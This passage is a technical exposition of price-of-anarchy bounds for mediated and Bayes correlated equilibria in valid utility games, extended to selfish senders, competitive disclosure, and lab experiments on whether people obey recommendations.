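Let $f(X)$ be the total value when the players' choices make up the set $X$. Fujii assumes that $f$ is monotone, meaning that an extra choice never lowers the total. It is also submodular, meaning that an extra choice $c$ adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it:

$$f(X\cup\{c\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{c\})-f(Y)\qquad\text{whenever } X\subseteq Y \text{ and } c\notin Y.$$

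For example, a volunteer adds 1 to an empty task and nothing to a task that already has someone on it.

Two more conditions concern payoffs. Write $f(a)$ for the value of everyone's choices $a$, and $f(a_{-i})$ for the value without player $i$. The conditions are

$$\sum_i u_i(a)\le f(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i(a)\ge f(a)-f(a_{-i}).$$

Adrian Vetta introduced valid utility games in 2002. In these games, the players together get no more than the total value, and each gets at least what their own choice adds to it. If every player gets exactly what their choice adds, the game is a basic utility game. The volunteers' game is valid but not basic, because two people on the same task each get half the credit, although the task would still get done if one of them left.

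Vetta proved that every Nash equilibrium of a valid utility game achieves at least half the optimal total welfare, as *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) recounts. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) obtains the same guarantee for its model of competition by showing that the model meets Vetta's conditions.

An example in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that an equilibrium can reach only half of the best possible total welfare. In a version with volunteers, Ana can do either of two tasks, while Ben can do only the first or stay at home. If Ana does the first task, Ben has nothing to add and stays at home, and Ana gains nothing by switching to the second, so one task gets done instead of two. The paper also proves that the guarantee stays at one half when players care partly about total welfare.

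In a basic game, the best equilibrium achieves the highest possible total welfare. When a player switches tasks, their payoff changes by exactly as much as total welfare does, so nobody can gain by switching when total welfare is at its highest.

In other valid games, even the best equilibrium may achieve little more than half of the optimal welfare. Suppose ten volunteers can all do a popular task worth 10, and each also has a task of their own worth 0.9. The popular task gives each volunteer who chooses it at least 1, however many others do, so all ten choose it and total welfare is 10. The optimum is 18.1, with one volunteer on the popular task and the other nine on their own tasks. No mediator can raise total welfare, because each volunteer prefers the popular task whatever the others do.

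### Mediators that know the types and mediators that ask

Suppose the mediator recommends the actions $a$ with probability $\sigma(a\mid t)$ when the types are $t$. If it has to ask the players for their types, the outcome is a communication equilibrium when no player can gain by misreporting, disobeying or both. Formally, for every type $t_i$, every possible report $t_i'$ and every rule $\phi$ that turns recommendations into actions available to type $t_i$,

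$$\mathrm{E}_{t_{-i}\mid t_i}\,\mathrm{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\big[u_i(a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{E}_{t_{-i}\mid t_i}\,\mathrm{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t_i',\,t_{-i})}\big[u_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the player has reported $t_i'$, and this report also changes what the mediator tells everyone else. If the mediator knows the types or can verify the reports, the condition has to hold only for $t_i'=t_i$, and the outcome is a Bayesian solution. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium there is no mediator, and players choose independently, knowing only their own types.

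Fujii uses "Bayes correlated equilibria" as a collective name for several mediated equilibria, including both of these. Bergemann and Morris use it for a single set, and their designer may also know facts that the players would lack even if they pooled their information. When there are no such facts, as in Fujii's games, Bergemann and Morris's set consists of the Bayesian solutions.

A scaled-down version of one of Fujii's examples shows how much the mediator's knowledge matters. There are four tasks, each worth 1. Each of two newcomers can do only one task, drawn at random independently of the other's, and must do it. Two veterans can do any task. Veterans on the same task share its credit, and a newcomer gets credit only if no veteran is there.

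The newcomers do 1.75 tasks on average, because a quarter of the time they end up on the same task. The best plan sends the veterans to two of the remaining tasks, which brings the average total to 3.75. A mediator that knows where the newcomers are can achieve this, since each veteran gets full credit. A mediator that has to ask the newcomers where they are can also achieve it, because newcomers who tell the truth keep the veterans away from their tasks.

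A malicious mediator that knows the types can pair each veteran with a newcomer at random and send the veteran to the newcomer's task. The veterans then add nothing, and total welfare is 1.75. A veteran told to do task 1 learns only that a newcomer is there. The other veteran is equally likely to be on any of the four tasks, so the veteran has an expected payoff of 0.875 from every task and no reason to disobey.

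The mediator could not carry out this plan if it had to rely on the newcomer to name the task, because the newcomer would gain by lying. A truthful newcomer would always get nothing, while one who named a false task would send the veteran elsewhere and have an expected payoff of 0.75.

| Mediator | Lowest total welfare | Highest total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| Has to ask for the types | About 2.7 | 3.75 |
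| Knows the types | 1.75 | 3.75 |

Without a mediator, the veterans either settle on different tasks, for a total of 2.88, or each pick one at random, for 2.73. A mediator that knows the players' types can do anything that a mediator that has to ask for them can, so knowing the types can only widen the range of possible totals, upward, downward or both. In this game, a malicious mediator that has to ask can barely lower total welfare, while a benevolent one can raise it as much as if it already knew the types.

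### Guarantees across all games

Fujii looks for bounds that hold in every game of a given kind. The table shows total welfare in the worst or best equilibrium of the least favourable game, as a share of the highest possible. The number of players is $n$.

| | No mediator | Has to ask | Knows the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Bayes–Nash | Communication | Bayesian solution |
| Price of anarchy, valid games, independent types | 1/2 | 1/2 | Between 0.316 and 0.441 |
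| Price of anarchy, valid games, correlated types | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | Order $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Price of stability, basic games, independent types | $1-1/e\approx0.632$ | At most 4/5 | 1 |
| Price of stability, basic games, correlated types | Order $1/\sqrt n$ | At most 4/5 | 1 |

The column for no mediator also covers a mediator that cannot ask players their types and instead gives each player a list of instructions, one for each type they might have.

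When types are correlated, every guarantee about the worst equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows, and so does the guarantee about the best equilibrium if there is no mediator. In a basic game, a benevolent mediator that knows the types can still achieve the highest possible total welfare by recommending the best choices for each list of types. Players would have no reason to depart from these choices even if they knew everyone's type, so they have none when they know less.

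### What players lose by choosing separately

The numbers for games without a mediator come from what Fujii calls the strategy representability gap. A strategy $s_i$ is a plan that gives player $i$ an action for each type they might have. The gap compares the best set of such plans with the best choices for someone who sees all the types:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\max_s\ \mathrm{E}_t\big[f(s(t))\big]}{\mathrm{E}_t\big[\max_a f(a)\big]},$$

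where the lower maximum covers all the actions available to players with types $t$. The gap has nothing to do with selfishness, since it would remain if all the players wanted to maximise total welfare.

Suppose there are 1,000 volunteers and 1,000 tasks, and each volunteer has a list of about 14 randomly selected tasks they can do. Someone who saw all the lists could almost certainly assign a different task to every volunteer. But if each volunteer sees only their own list, they can complete at most 637 tasks on average, even if they agree in advance on how each will choose from any list. Under any plan, a volunteer can choose a particular task no more often than it appears on their list, so many tasks end up with more than one volunteer or none. As the number of volunteers and tasks grows, the maximum average share of tasks completed approaches $1-1/e$.

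When types are independent, the gap is never larger than this. Each player can work out how likely the optimal plan is to assign each action to someone of their type, averaging over the others' possible types, and then choose at random with those probabilities. Each action is then as likely as under the optimal plan, but the players choose independently, so some of their choices coincide. A general result on submodular functions limits the resulting loss to at most $1/e$ of the optimal plan's total welfare.

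The loss can be far larger when types are correlated. Suppose there are 100 volunteers and ten kinds of work, with 100 tasks of each kind. Each volunteer holds a card that lists one task of each kind. On any given day, every card lists a different task for one kind of work, but all the cards list the same task for each of the other nine. If everyone chose the kind for which the cards differ, they would complete 100 tasks. Two volunteers could identify that kind by comparing cards, but if each sees only their own card, nobody can tell which it is, and Fujii's argument shows that no plan completes more than 20 tasks on average. With $n$ players and $\sqrt n$ kinds of work, the gap in this example is at most $2/\sqrt n$. Fujii proves that it is never below about $0.28/\sqrt n$ in any game of this class.

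In a basic game, the best set of separate plans is an equilibrium, so the price of stability without a mediator equals the gap.

These results assume that types affect total welfare only by determining which actions players can take. Without this assumption, the gap can fall to order $1/n$. In Fujii's example, $n$ players each try to guess the same secret number from $n$ possibilities. A player can learn nothing about the number from their own type alone, so on average only one player guesses correctly. But two neighbouring players could find it by subtracting one of their types from the other.

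### What asking costs a benevolent mediator

Players sometimes have a reason to mislead even a mediator that wants to help. In Fujii's example, recast here with volunteers, Ana can do only one job, which is equally likely to be a major job worth 2 or a minor one worth very little. Ben can either take a shift that covers both jobs or do a separate task worth 1. Each gets credit for the value they add.

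If Ana can do only the minor job, Ben should take the shift, which gives total welfare of about 2. If Ana is doing the major job, he should do the separate task, which gives 3. The average is 2.5, and a mediator that knew Ana's type could achieve it. But whichever job Ana does, she gets credit only if Ben stays off the shift, so she would give whichever report was more likely to send him to the separate task. The mediator therefore can't use her report. Ben, who learns nothing, expects slightly more from the shift and always takes it. Total welfare is 2, or four fifths of the optimum. Fujii does not determine whether some other basic game has a lower ratio.

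*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) finds a similar loss in a different class of games, where players want to do more when others do more. Whenever sharing information could raise the players' total payoff, a mediator that has to ask players for their types achieves a strictly lower total than one that knows them.

In one example, firms set prices for competing products. If each firm's production cost is private, a mediator that has to ask firms for their costs can't change what they do at all. If each firm's demand is private instead, the mediator can help only when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Each firm wants its rivals to charge high prices, so it is tempted to exaggerate its demand. The mediator can reward a firm for reporting low demand by sometimes revealing that every firm has done so.

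Dai and Merotto also prove that no player, whatever their type, does worse in a communication equilibrium of these games than without communication. A malicious mediator that has to ask therefore cannot harm the firms. (Their customers' payoffs are not part of this calculation.)

### Why total welfare cannot fall below half

Vetta's guarantee has a short proof when everyone knows everything. Let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the choices with the highest total value. Then

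$$f(a)\ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(a)\ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ \ge\ \sum_i\big[f(a_i^*,a_{-i})-f(a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ f(a^*)-f(a).$$

The first step holds because payoffs add up to no more than total welfare. The second holds because no player can gain by switching to their part of the optimal plan, and the third because a player who switched would get at least what they added to total welfare. The last step uses diminishing returns. Adding all the optimal choices to the existing ones would bring total welfare to at least $f(a^*)$, and each choice would add no more alongside the others than it would if only that player switched. Comparing the two ends of the chain gives $2f(a)\ge f(a^*)$.

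Tim Roughgarden generalised arguments of this form into a method called smoothness. Such a proof compares what players get in equilibrium only with what each could get by switching to one fixed alternative. It therefore still works if a mediator correlates the players' choices, because any player could ignore the advice and take that alternative.

When types are private, a player's part in the optimal plan depends on types they don't know. Fujii solves this by considering a player who invents a type for everybody, drawing each from the prior. This player reports their own invented type to the mediator, ignores the recommendation, and plays their part in the optimal plan for their true type and the others' invented types. If types are independent, the others' actions are independent of the types that determine this player's choice, and the chain of inequalities holds on average. In a communication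 equilibrium no player can gain from any combination of lying and disobeying, including this one, so total welfare is at least half the optimum.

This argument does not apply to Bayesian solutions, because a mediator that knows the types would detect the false report. Each player could still switch to their part of the best set of separate plans, so total welfare is at least half of what those plans achieve. For independent types, those plans achieve at least $1-1/e$ of the optimum, so total welfare is at least 0.316 of the optimum.

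The upper figure of 0.441 comes from the full version of the game with newcomers and veterans. There are $n$ tasks, $n/2$ newcomers and $n/2$ veterans, and a malicious mediator again sends each veteran to a newcomer's task. With four tasks, total welfare was 47% of the optimum. As $n$ grows, the share falls to

$$\frac{1-e^{-1/2}}{\tfrac32-e^{-1/2}}\approx0.440.$$

Changing the proportions lowers it slightly, to about 0.433 with 57 newcomers and 57 veterans for every 100 tasks. Nobody has found the exact worst case. The game is not basic, because the veterans get credit for tasks that the newcomers would have done anyway. Fujii leaves open whether a mediator that knows the types can push total welfare below half in a basic game.

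All of these guarantees assume that the players reach an equilibrium. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* notes that players who keep switching to their best option may never settle, and that in some valid games their total welfare then falls further behind the optimum as the number of players grows. In *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, Fujii (2023) shows that average play does approach a communication equilibrium when players repeat a game many times and adjust their behaviour to reduce a form of regret that includes regret at not having reported a different type. Fujii also gives an efficient algorithm for learning this way.

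### The same limits for a selfish sender

Fujii's limits also apply to senders that seek their own payoff. The conditions under which players obey recommendations do not depend on the designer's aim, so a sender with the same access to information as one of Fujii's mediators can bring about only outcomes in the same class of equilibria. The price of anarchy for that class therefore limits how much total welfare a selfish sender can destroy.

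Suppose a sponsor of task 1 earns 1 for each veteran who does it. The sponsor's best scheme sends both veterans to task 1 with probability 1/7, and otherwise sends one there and the other to one of the remaining three tasks at random. A veteran told to do task 1 then thinks the other is equally likely to be on any of the four tasks, and obeys. The sponsor gets an average of 1.14 veterans, compared with 1 if one veteran had settled on task 1 and the other on a different task. If the sponsor uses no information about the newcomers, total welfare is 2.79, or 75% of the optimum. The malicious mediator that knew the types reduced welfare to 47% of the optimum.

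Which limit applies depends on what the sender knows. With independent types, a sender that has to ask players for their types must leave at least half the optimal total welfare in any valid game. If the sender already knows the types, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.316 of the optimum. These limits don't count the sender's own payoff, and they apply only to the total, so individual players can still get nothing, as the newcomers did in the malicious scheme above.

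The argument fails when the sender alone knows a fact that affects payoffs. In the game from Nachbar and Xu with a single player, only one of $n$ actions gives any payoff. A sender that wants the player to fail can say nothing, which leaves the player with $1/n$ of the possible value on average, even though the price of anarchy is 1. A player who ignores the sender cannot follow the optimal plan, because that plan depends on what only the sender knows.

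A weaker guarantee still holds if the conditions for a valid game are met in every state. Total welfare is then at least half of what players could achieve without the sender, using the best set of plans based only on what each already knows. This is because each player could still ignore the sender and follow their part of those plans. The guarantee does not cover the welfare players lose by missing what the sender could have told them. In the single-player game, it guarantees only half of $1/n$.

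A selfish sender with private information may still help the players if its interests match theirs. Nachbar and Xu imagine the leader of a bank robbery, who takes a cut of the total haul and knows which of two safes is empty. Each of the two robbers can try a safe or take cash, which is worth, say, 0.5. The full safe contains a gold bar worth 0.6 and a fragile crystal worth 1, which survives only if the first robber opens the safe and the second carries it out. If the leader tells both robbers which safe is full, in one equilibrium they sometimes both go for it and get in each other's way, and the expected haul is 1.05. If the leader tells only the first robber, the second always takes the cash and picks up the crystal on the way out, and the haul is 1.6.

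### Senders who compete to be chosen

A receiver may also hear from several selfish senders, each of whom controls part of the information. Job applicants, for example, decide how much to reveal about themselves. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) studies how much an employer who can hire up to $k$ applicants loses from their rivalry. The applicants' qualities are independent. Before learning their own quality, each applicant commits to a rule for disclosing information about it. The employer then hires those with the highest expected quality.

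Here welfare means the total quality of the people hired, not counting the applicants' own payoffs. The ratio is also inverted compared with Fujii's. It divides welfare under full disclosure by welfare in the worst equilibrium, so 1 is ideal and higher is worse. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it is at most $11+5\sqrt5$, or about 22.2, so the employer always gets at least 4.5% of what full disclosure would give.

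Suppose an employer chooses one of ten applicants, each with quality 1 with probability 0.1 and quality 0 otherwise. Each applicant cares only about getting the job. If they all say nothing, the employer expects a quality of 0.1, and if they all disclose their quality, it expects 0.65. Neither is an equilibrium. If the other nine disclose everything, an applicant who says nothing gets the job whenever all nine turn out to be bad, so they have a 39% chance of getting it, compared with 10% if they also disclose. If the other nine say nothing, an applicant who occasionally admits to being bad looks slightly better the rest of the time, and then always gets the job.

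In the symmetric equilibrium, applicants disclose part of the truth in a way that makes their chance of getting the job equal to the quality the employer expects of them. An applicant's expected quality must average 0.1 whatever they disclose, so no other disclosure rule can improve their chances. The employer expects a quality of 0.53 from the applicant it hires, which is 81% of the expected quality under full disclosure. An agency that represented all ten applicants and had no interest in quality could disclose nothing and leave the employer with an expected quality of 0.1.

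The ratio can be worse than in this example, approaching 2 when there are many applicants and good ones are very rare. The worst case lies somewhere between 2 and 22.2. The ratio is at most 4 if all applicants have the same distribution of quality, care only about getting the job and compete for a single position.

The proof of this last bound rests on what an applicant could gain by revealing only whether they are in the top $2/N$ of the distribution, where $N$ is the number of applicants. Some applicant gets the job with probability at most $1/N$. If the best applicant in equilibrium looked worse than an average member of that top group more than half the time, this applicant could switch to the new rule and get the job with probability above $\tfrac12\times\tfrac2N=\tfrac1N$. So at least half the time, the employer must hire someone who looks at least as good as the average member of the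 top $2/N$. That average is at least half the average of the top $1/N$, which is the most the employer could expect even under full disclosure. The employer therefore gets at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ of the full-disclosure value in expectation.

The general bound assumes that an applicant's value for the job never falls as their quality rises, and that no applicant would harm the employer. Without the second assumption, the bound can fail. If the employer has to hire someone and every quality in the example is lowered by 0.52, the applicants behave as before, because they care only about getting the job. The employer now expects 0.006 in equilibrium and 0.131 under full disclosure, a ratio of about 21. Lowering the qualities slightly more can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

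## Experiments: do people follow the recommendations?

The schemes in the earlier sections work only if players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule and follow a recommendation whenever doing so is in their interest. Experimenters have tested both assumptions with designers that seek either total welfare or their own payoff.

### A policy built to maximise the group's total

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, ran an online experiment modelled on the allocation of a scarce vaccine when experts know better than patients who would benefit most and nobody can be forced to take it or to wait. The 2,600 American participants were put in groups of four, each with two places for option A and two for option B. Everyone named the option they preferred. A computer then went through the members in random order and gave each their choice if a place was left. Total welfare is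 the sum of the four members' points.

Option A was worth 300 points to everyone, but the value of B varied from person to person. In Scenario 1 it was 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. In Scenario 2 each of these values was 100 points lower. Every participant faced both scenarios, with no feedback in between, and received one of three kinds of information:

- **No information:** they knew only the odds.
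- **Full information:** they knew exactly what B was worth to them.
- **A recommendation:** the computer found the allocation with the highest total, choosing at random if there were several, and privately told each member which option to pick. Participants knew that it worked this way.

Full information wastes some places. In Scenario 1, a member for whom B is worth 300 points is indifferent between A and B, and may take a place that would be worth 500 to someone further down the queue. The recommendation avoids this, and members have good reason to follow it. By Bayes's rule, someone told to pick B should expect it to be worth 374 points, 74 more than A. Someone told to pick A also gains 74 by obeying. But in Scenario 2, a member told to pick B should expect only 274 points, and would refuse if self-interested.

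The table compares the average group totals with those expected from self-interested, risk-neutral players who follow Bayes's rule and choose at random when indifferent.

| Information | Scenario 1, expected | Scenario 1, observed | Scenario 2, expected | Scenario 2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,195 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Recommendation | 1,348 | 1,262 | 1,000 | 1,031 |
| Full | 1,300 | 1,278 | 1,093 | 1,077 |
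| Highest possible total | 1,348 | | 1,148 | |

In Scenario 1 the recommendation did better than no information but did not beat full information. The 16-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance. In Scenario 2 full information did significantly better than the recommendation.

The policy failed in Scenario 1 because participants followed only 74% of the recommendations. If each member independently obeys 74% of the time and otherwise picks the other option, the expected total is 1,262, exactly what the groups achieved. Participants would have had to follow about 80% of the recommendations to match the total observed under full information. In simulations by Dasgupta and colleagues, the policy beats full information only if at least 70% to 80% of people obey, depending on what the others do.

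### Why people disobeyed

Dasgupta and colleagues had checked beforehand that the policy would still work if people departed from the theory in some common ways. In Scenario 1, following the recommendation remains the best choice for people with a wide range of attitudes to risk, even if their beliefs move only 40% as far as Bayes's rule requires. It also remains the best choice for people who are altruistic.

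They attribute the failure mainly to misunderstanding. About 63% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. In Scenario 2, 38% of those told to pick B did so against their own interest, and participants who had made mistakes in the quiz were less likely to choose the option that paid them most (77%, compared with 85% of the others). Few participants mentioned wanting to help their group or please the experimenters.

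This explanation fits Scenario 2 better than Scenario 1, where quiz mistakes did not predict who would disobey. In their own accounts, about half the participants either said they had ignored the recommendation or didn't mention it, and many described weighing the risks and benefits of the two options. They may not have realised that the recommendation changed the odds. Dasgupta and colleagues also point to an experiment by Guillen and Hing (2014), in which participants chose the correct strategy less often when they received advice, even correct advice, than when they received none.

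They conclude that a policy can satisfy obedience without people seeing that it does, and call for research on stricter conditions that account for simplicity. Mechanism designers already distinguish rules that make honesty the best choice from rules that also make it obvious that honesty is best.

The experiment may overstate how often people would disobey recommendations from a service they used regularly, because participants made each choice only once and almost half failed an attention check at the end. But obedience was about as low in Lu's laboratory experiment on congestion.

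Recommendations can still raise welfare when they are tailored to the individual. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an online experiment on product ratings. When consumers had the same tastes, average ratings raised their earnings. When tastes differed, average ratings only shifted earnings towards the type of consumer that early ratings happened to favour. Algorithmic recommendations and ratings filtered by consumer type both restored the gains.

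### The prosecutor's problem with coloured balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether senders know how to use commitment and how receivers respond. Their 2019 working paper describes the experiment, which involved 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver guessed the ball's colour and earned $2 if right, while the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

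Before the draw, the sender chose how often each colour would produce each message. As in the courtroom example, a sender who must follow this rule does best by reporting "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. A Bayesian receiver then guesses red two thirds of the time.

In some sessions the rule was binding 20% or 80% of the time. When it was not binding, the message came from a second rule that the sender chose after seeing the ball. The experimenters also varied whether senders could lie or could only withhold the colour. They measured how informative a sender's messages were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages are useless to such a receiver, and 1 means they fully reveal the colour.

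| | Binding 20% of the time | Binding 80% | Always binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Senders can only withhold, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders can only withhold, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

On average, senders responded to commitment in the predicted direction. When they could lie and the first rule was binding 80% of the time, that rule scored 0.43, while the rule they chose after seeing the ball scored 0.02. When the first rule was always binding, senders who could lie revealed much less than those who could not, although the ability to lie should have made no difference.

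Fréchette and colleagues attribute this gap to what they call commitment blindness, where some senders choose a binding rule as if it were not binding. These senders always say "red" when they can lie, which tells the receiver nothing, and reveal everything when they can't. About 30% of strategies fitted this description when the rule was binding 80% of the time. A dislike of lying could not explain the gap, because it would make senders who can lie more informative, not less. A statistical model that allows for these different types of sender and for random mistakes reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap.

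Commitment blindness hurts the sender but not a Bayesian receiver, who earns $1.33 on average whether the sender always says "red" or uses the sender's best rule. The receiver earns $2 if the sender reveals everything.

Most receivers responded consistently to evidence, although they were not Bayesian. In a simpler version of the experiment with only two messages, they guessed red 57% of the time when the evidence made red more likely than not, and 11% of the time when it didn't. Almost nine in ten behaved as if they had a personal threshold for how likely red had to be, and kept to it in more than 80% of their guesses. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian receiver's. Some needed much stronger evidence than a Bayesian would, and others needed less. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When the evidence favoured red, they guessed red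 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% if it was "blue".

### Two receivers and three levels of pressure

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested Bergemann and Morris's investment game. In the first experiment, 432 participants played 60 rounds in changing pairs, with a computer recommending whether to invest. Participants earned 170 points if they didn't invest. The investments were complements in one version and substitutes in another. With complements, a participant who invested earned 210 points in the good state and 100 in the bad state if the partner also invested, but 180 in the good state and 70 in the bad state if the partner didn't.

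The computer always recommended investing in the good state, but three schemes differed in how often it also recommended investing in the bad state. The next table gives these frequencies for public signals with complements. The gain is what a participant told to invest could expect from obeying if the other participant also obeyed.

| Scheme | "Invest" in bad states | Gain from obeying, in points | Recommendations followed, all versions |
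|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19% | 22 | 90% |
| Close to the sender's optimum | 48% | 4 | 78% |
| Too aggressive | 71% | −6 | 66% |

In theory, participants should follow all the recommendations in the first two schemes but not in the third. In practice, obedience fell gradually across the schemes. Ziegler considers this a reasonable fit and finds that participants' choices were close to the best response to their own beliefs. His participants followed the recommendations more often than those of Dasgupta and colleagues did in Scenario 1, perhaps because they played 20 rounds of each scheme and saw the result each time.

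The experiment also offers some support for designers who trust players to coordinate rather than plan for the worst equilibrium, at least in a game with just two receivers. With complements, it is always an equilibrium for neither firm to invest, but only 4% of groups came close to this outcome, even under the second scheme.

Public signals worked better than expected. With complements, they raised investment by 9 percentage points more than private signals did. With substitutes, private signals should have done better, but the two did equally well. Ziegler gives two reasons: private signals are harder to reason about, which makes behaviour less predictable, and participants seemed to resent unequal treatment. Those who received a bad recommendation to invest while their partner was told not to invest became less willing to invest afterwards, but those whose partner received the same bad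 recommendation did not.

In a second experiment, with 360 participants, human senders earned 100 points for each receiver who invested. Senders most often chose the scheme close to the theoretical optimum, and when they chose another, it tended to be too aggressive. They expected pressure to reduce obedience but underestimated the effect.

### What slack costs a selfish sender

A sender's best scheme is fragile because it leaves the receiver indifferent. Suppose the judge in the courtroom example moves her beliefs only 80% as far as Bayes's rule requires. After the prosecutor's best investigation produces the result $g$, she thinks guilt 46% likely instead of 50%, so she acquits everyone and the prosecutor's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0. If he knows how she reasons, he can design an investigation after which a Bayesian would think guilt 55% likely. She then convicts, and his payoff is 0.3/0.55,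 or about 0.55, which is roughly a tenth less than the original 0.6.

Real senders face receivers with different thresholds. Let $\mu_0$ be the prior probability of the state in which receivers would do what the sender wants, and $\mu$ the probability that a Bayesian would assign to it after the sender's persuasive message. If the sender always sends the message in that state, Bayes's rule implies that it sends it with overall probability $\mu_0/\mu$. Let $F(\mu)$ be the share of receivers whom the message persuades. If no one acts without it, the sender's payoff is

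$$\frac{\mu_0}{\mu}\,F(\mu).$$

Stronger evidence persuades more receivers, but the sender can send the persuasive message less often. Suppose $\mu$ is the probability, given the message, that the recommended action is right for the receiver, and $F(\mu)$ is the share of receivers who follow the recommendation. The sender gains from strengthening the evidence as long as a 1% increase in $\mu$ raises $F(\mu)$ by more than 1%. If all receivers are Bayesian and share the same threshold, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, so the sender has no reason to raise $\mu$ further.

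Fréchette and colleagues estimated which rule would have earned senders the most, given how receivers actually behaved. When senders could lie and the rule was always binding, the best rule had an informativeness of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under this rule, the sender reports "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of 50%, which leaves a Bayesian receiver 57% sure that the ball is red. The sender says "red" 58% of the time instead of 67%, but more receivers believe it.

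In Ziegler's first experiment, slack reduced the sender's payoff little, if at all. On average across the versions of the game, 57% of recommendations were to invest under the cautious scheme, 67% under the second scheme and 75% under the aggressive one. If participants disobeyed only by refusing to invest, they actually invested about 47%, 45% and 41% of the time, respectively. The cautious scheme would then have been slightly better for the sender than the theoretically optimal one.

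### What disobedience means for total welfare

A benevolent designer's plan often leaves more room for error in people's beliefs. In the courtroom example, the designer discloses everything, so the judge is certain of guilt whenever she should convict. She still convicts correctly even if her beliefs move only 30% as far as they should. In the two-road example, the benevolent plan leaves some drivers indifferent, but protecting it against a modest error in their beliefs raised total cost by less than 1%.

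But slack alone was not enough for the policy that Dasgupta and colleagues tested to succeed. Participants lost an expected 74 points whenever they disobeyed and their choice counted, yet a quarter of them still disobeyed. At best, the policy could have beaten full information by only about 4%, so a little disobedience could make it worse than full information. For a benevolent designer in that position, telling people their own values is safer. Where full disclosure achieves no more than saying nothing, as on the two roads, a recommendation may be worth trying even if some people don't follow it.

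Some people follow advice that harms them, although the theoretical minimum for total welfare assumes that they refuse it. In Dasgupta and colleagues' Scenario 2, 38% of those told to pick B did so despite an expected loss of 26 points. Under Ziegler's aggressive scheme with complements, participants who followed the advice to invest could expect to earn less than the 170 points they would have got by never investing. A malicious mediator could therefore push such players' total welfare below the theoretical minimum, and an analyst who relies on that minimum could overestimate how well they will do.
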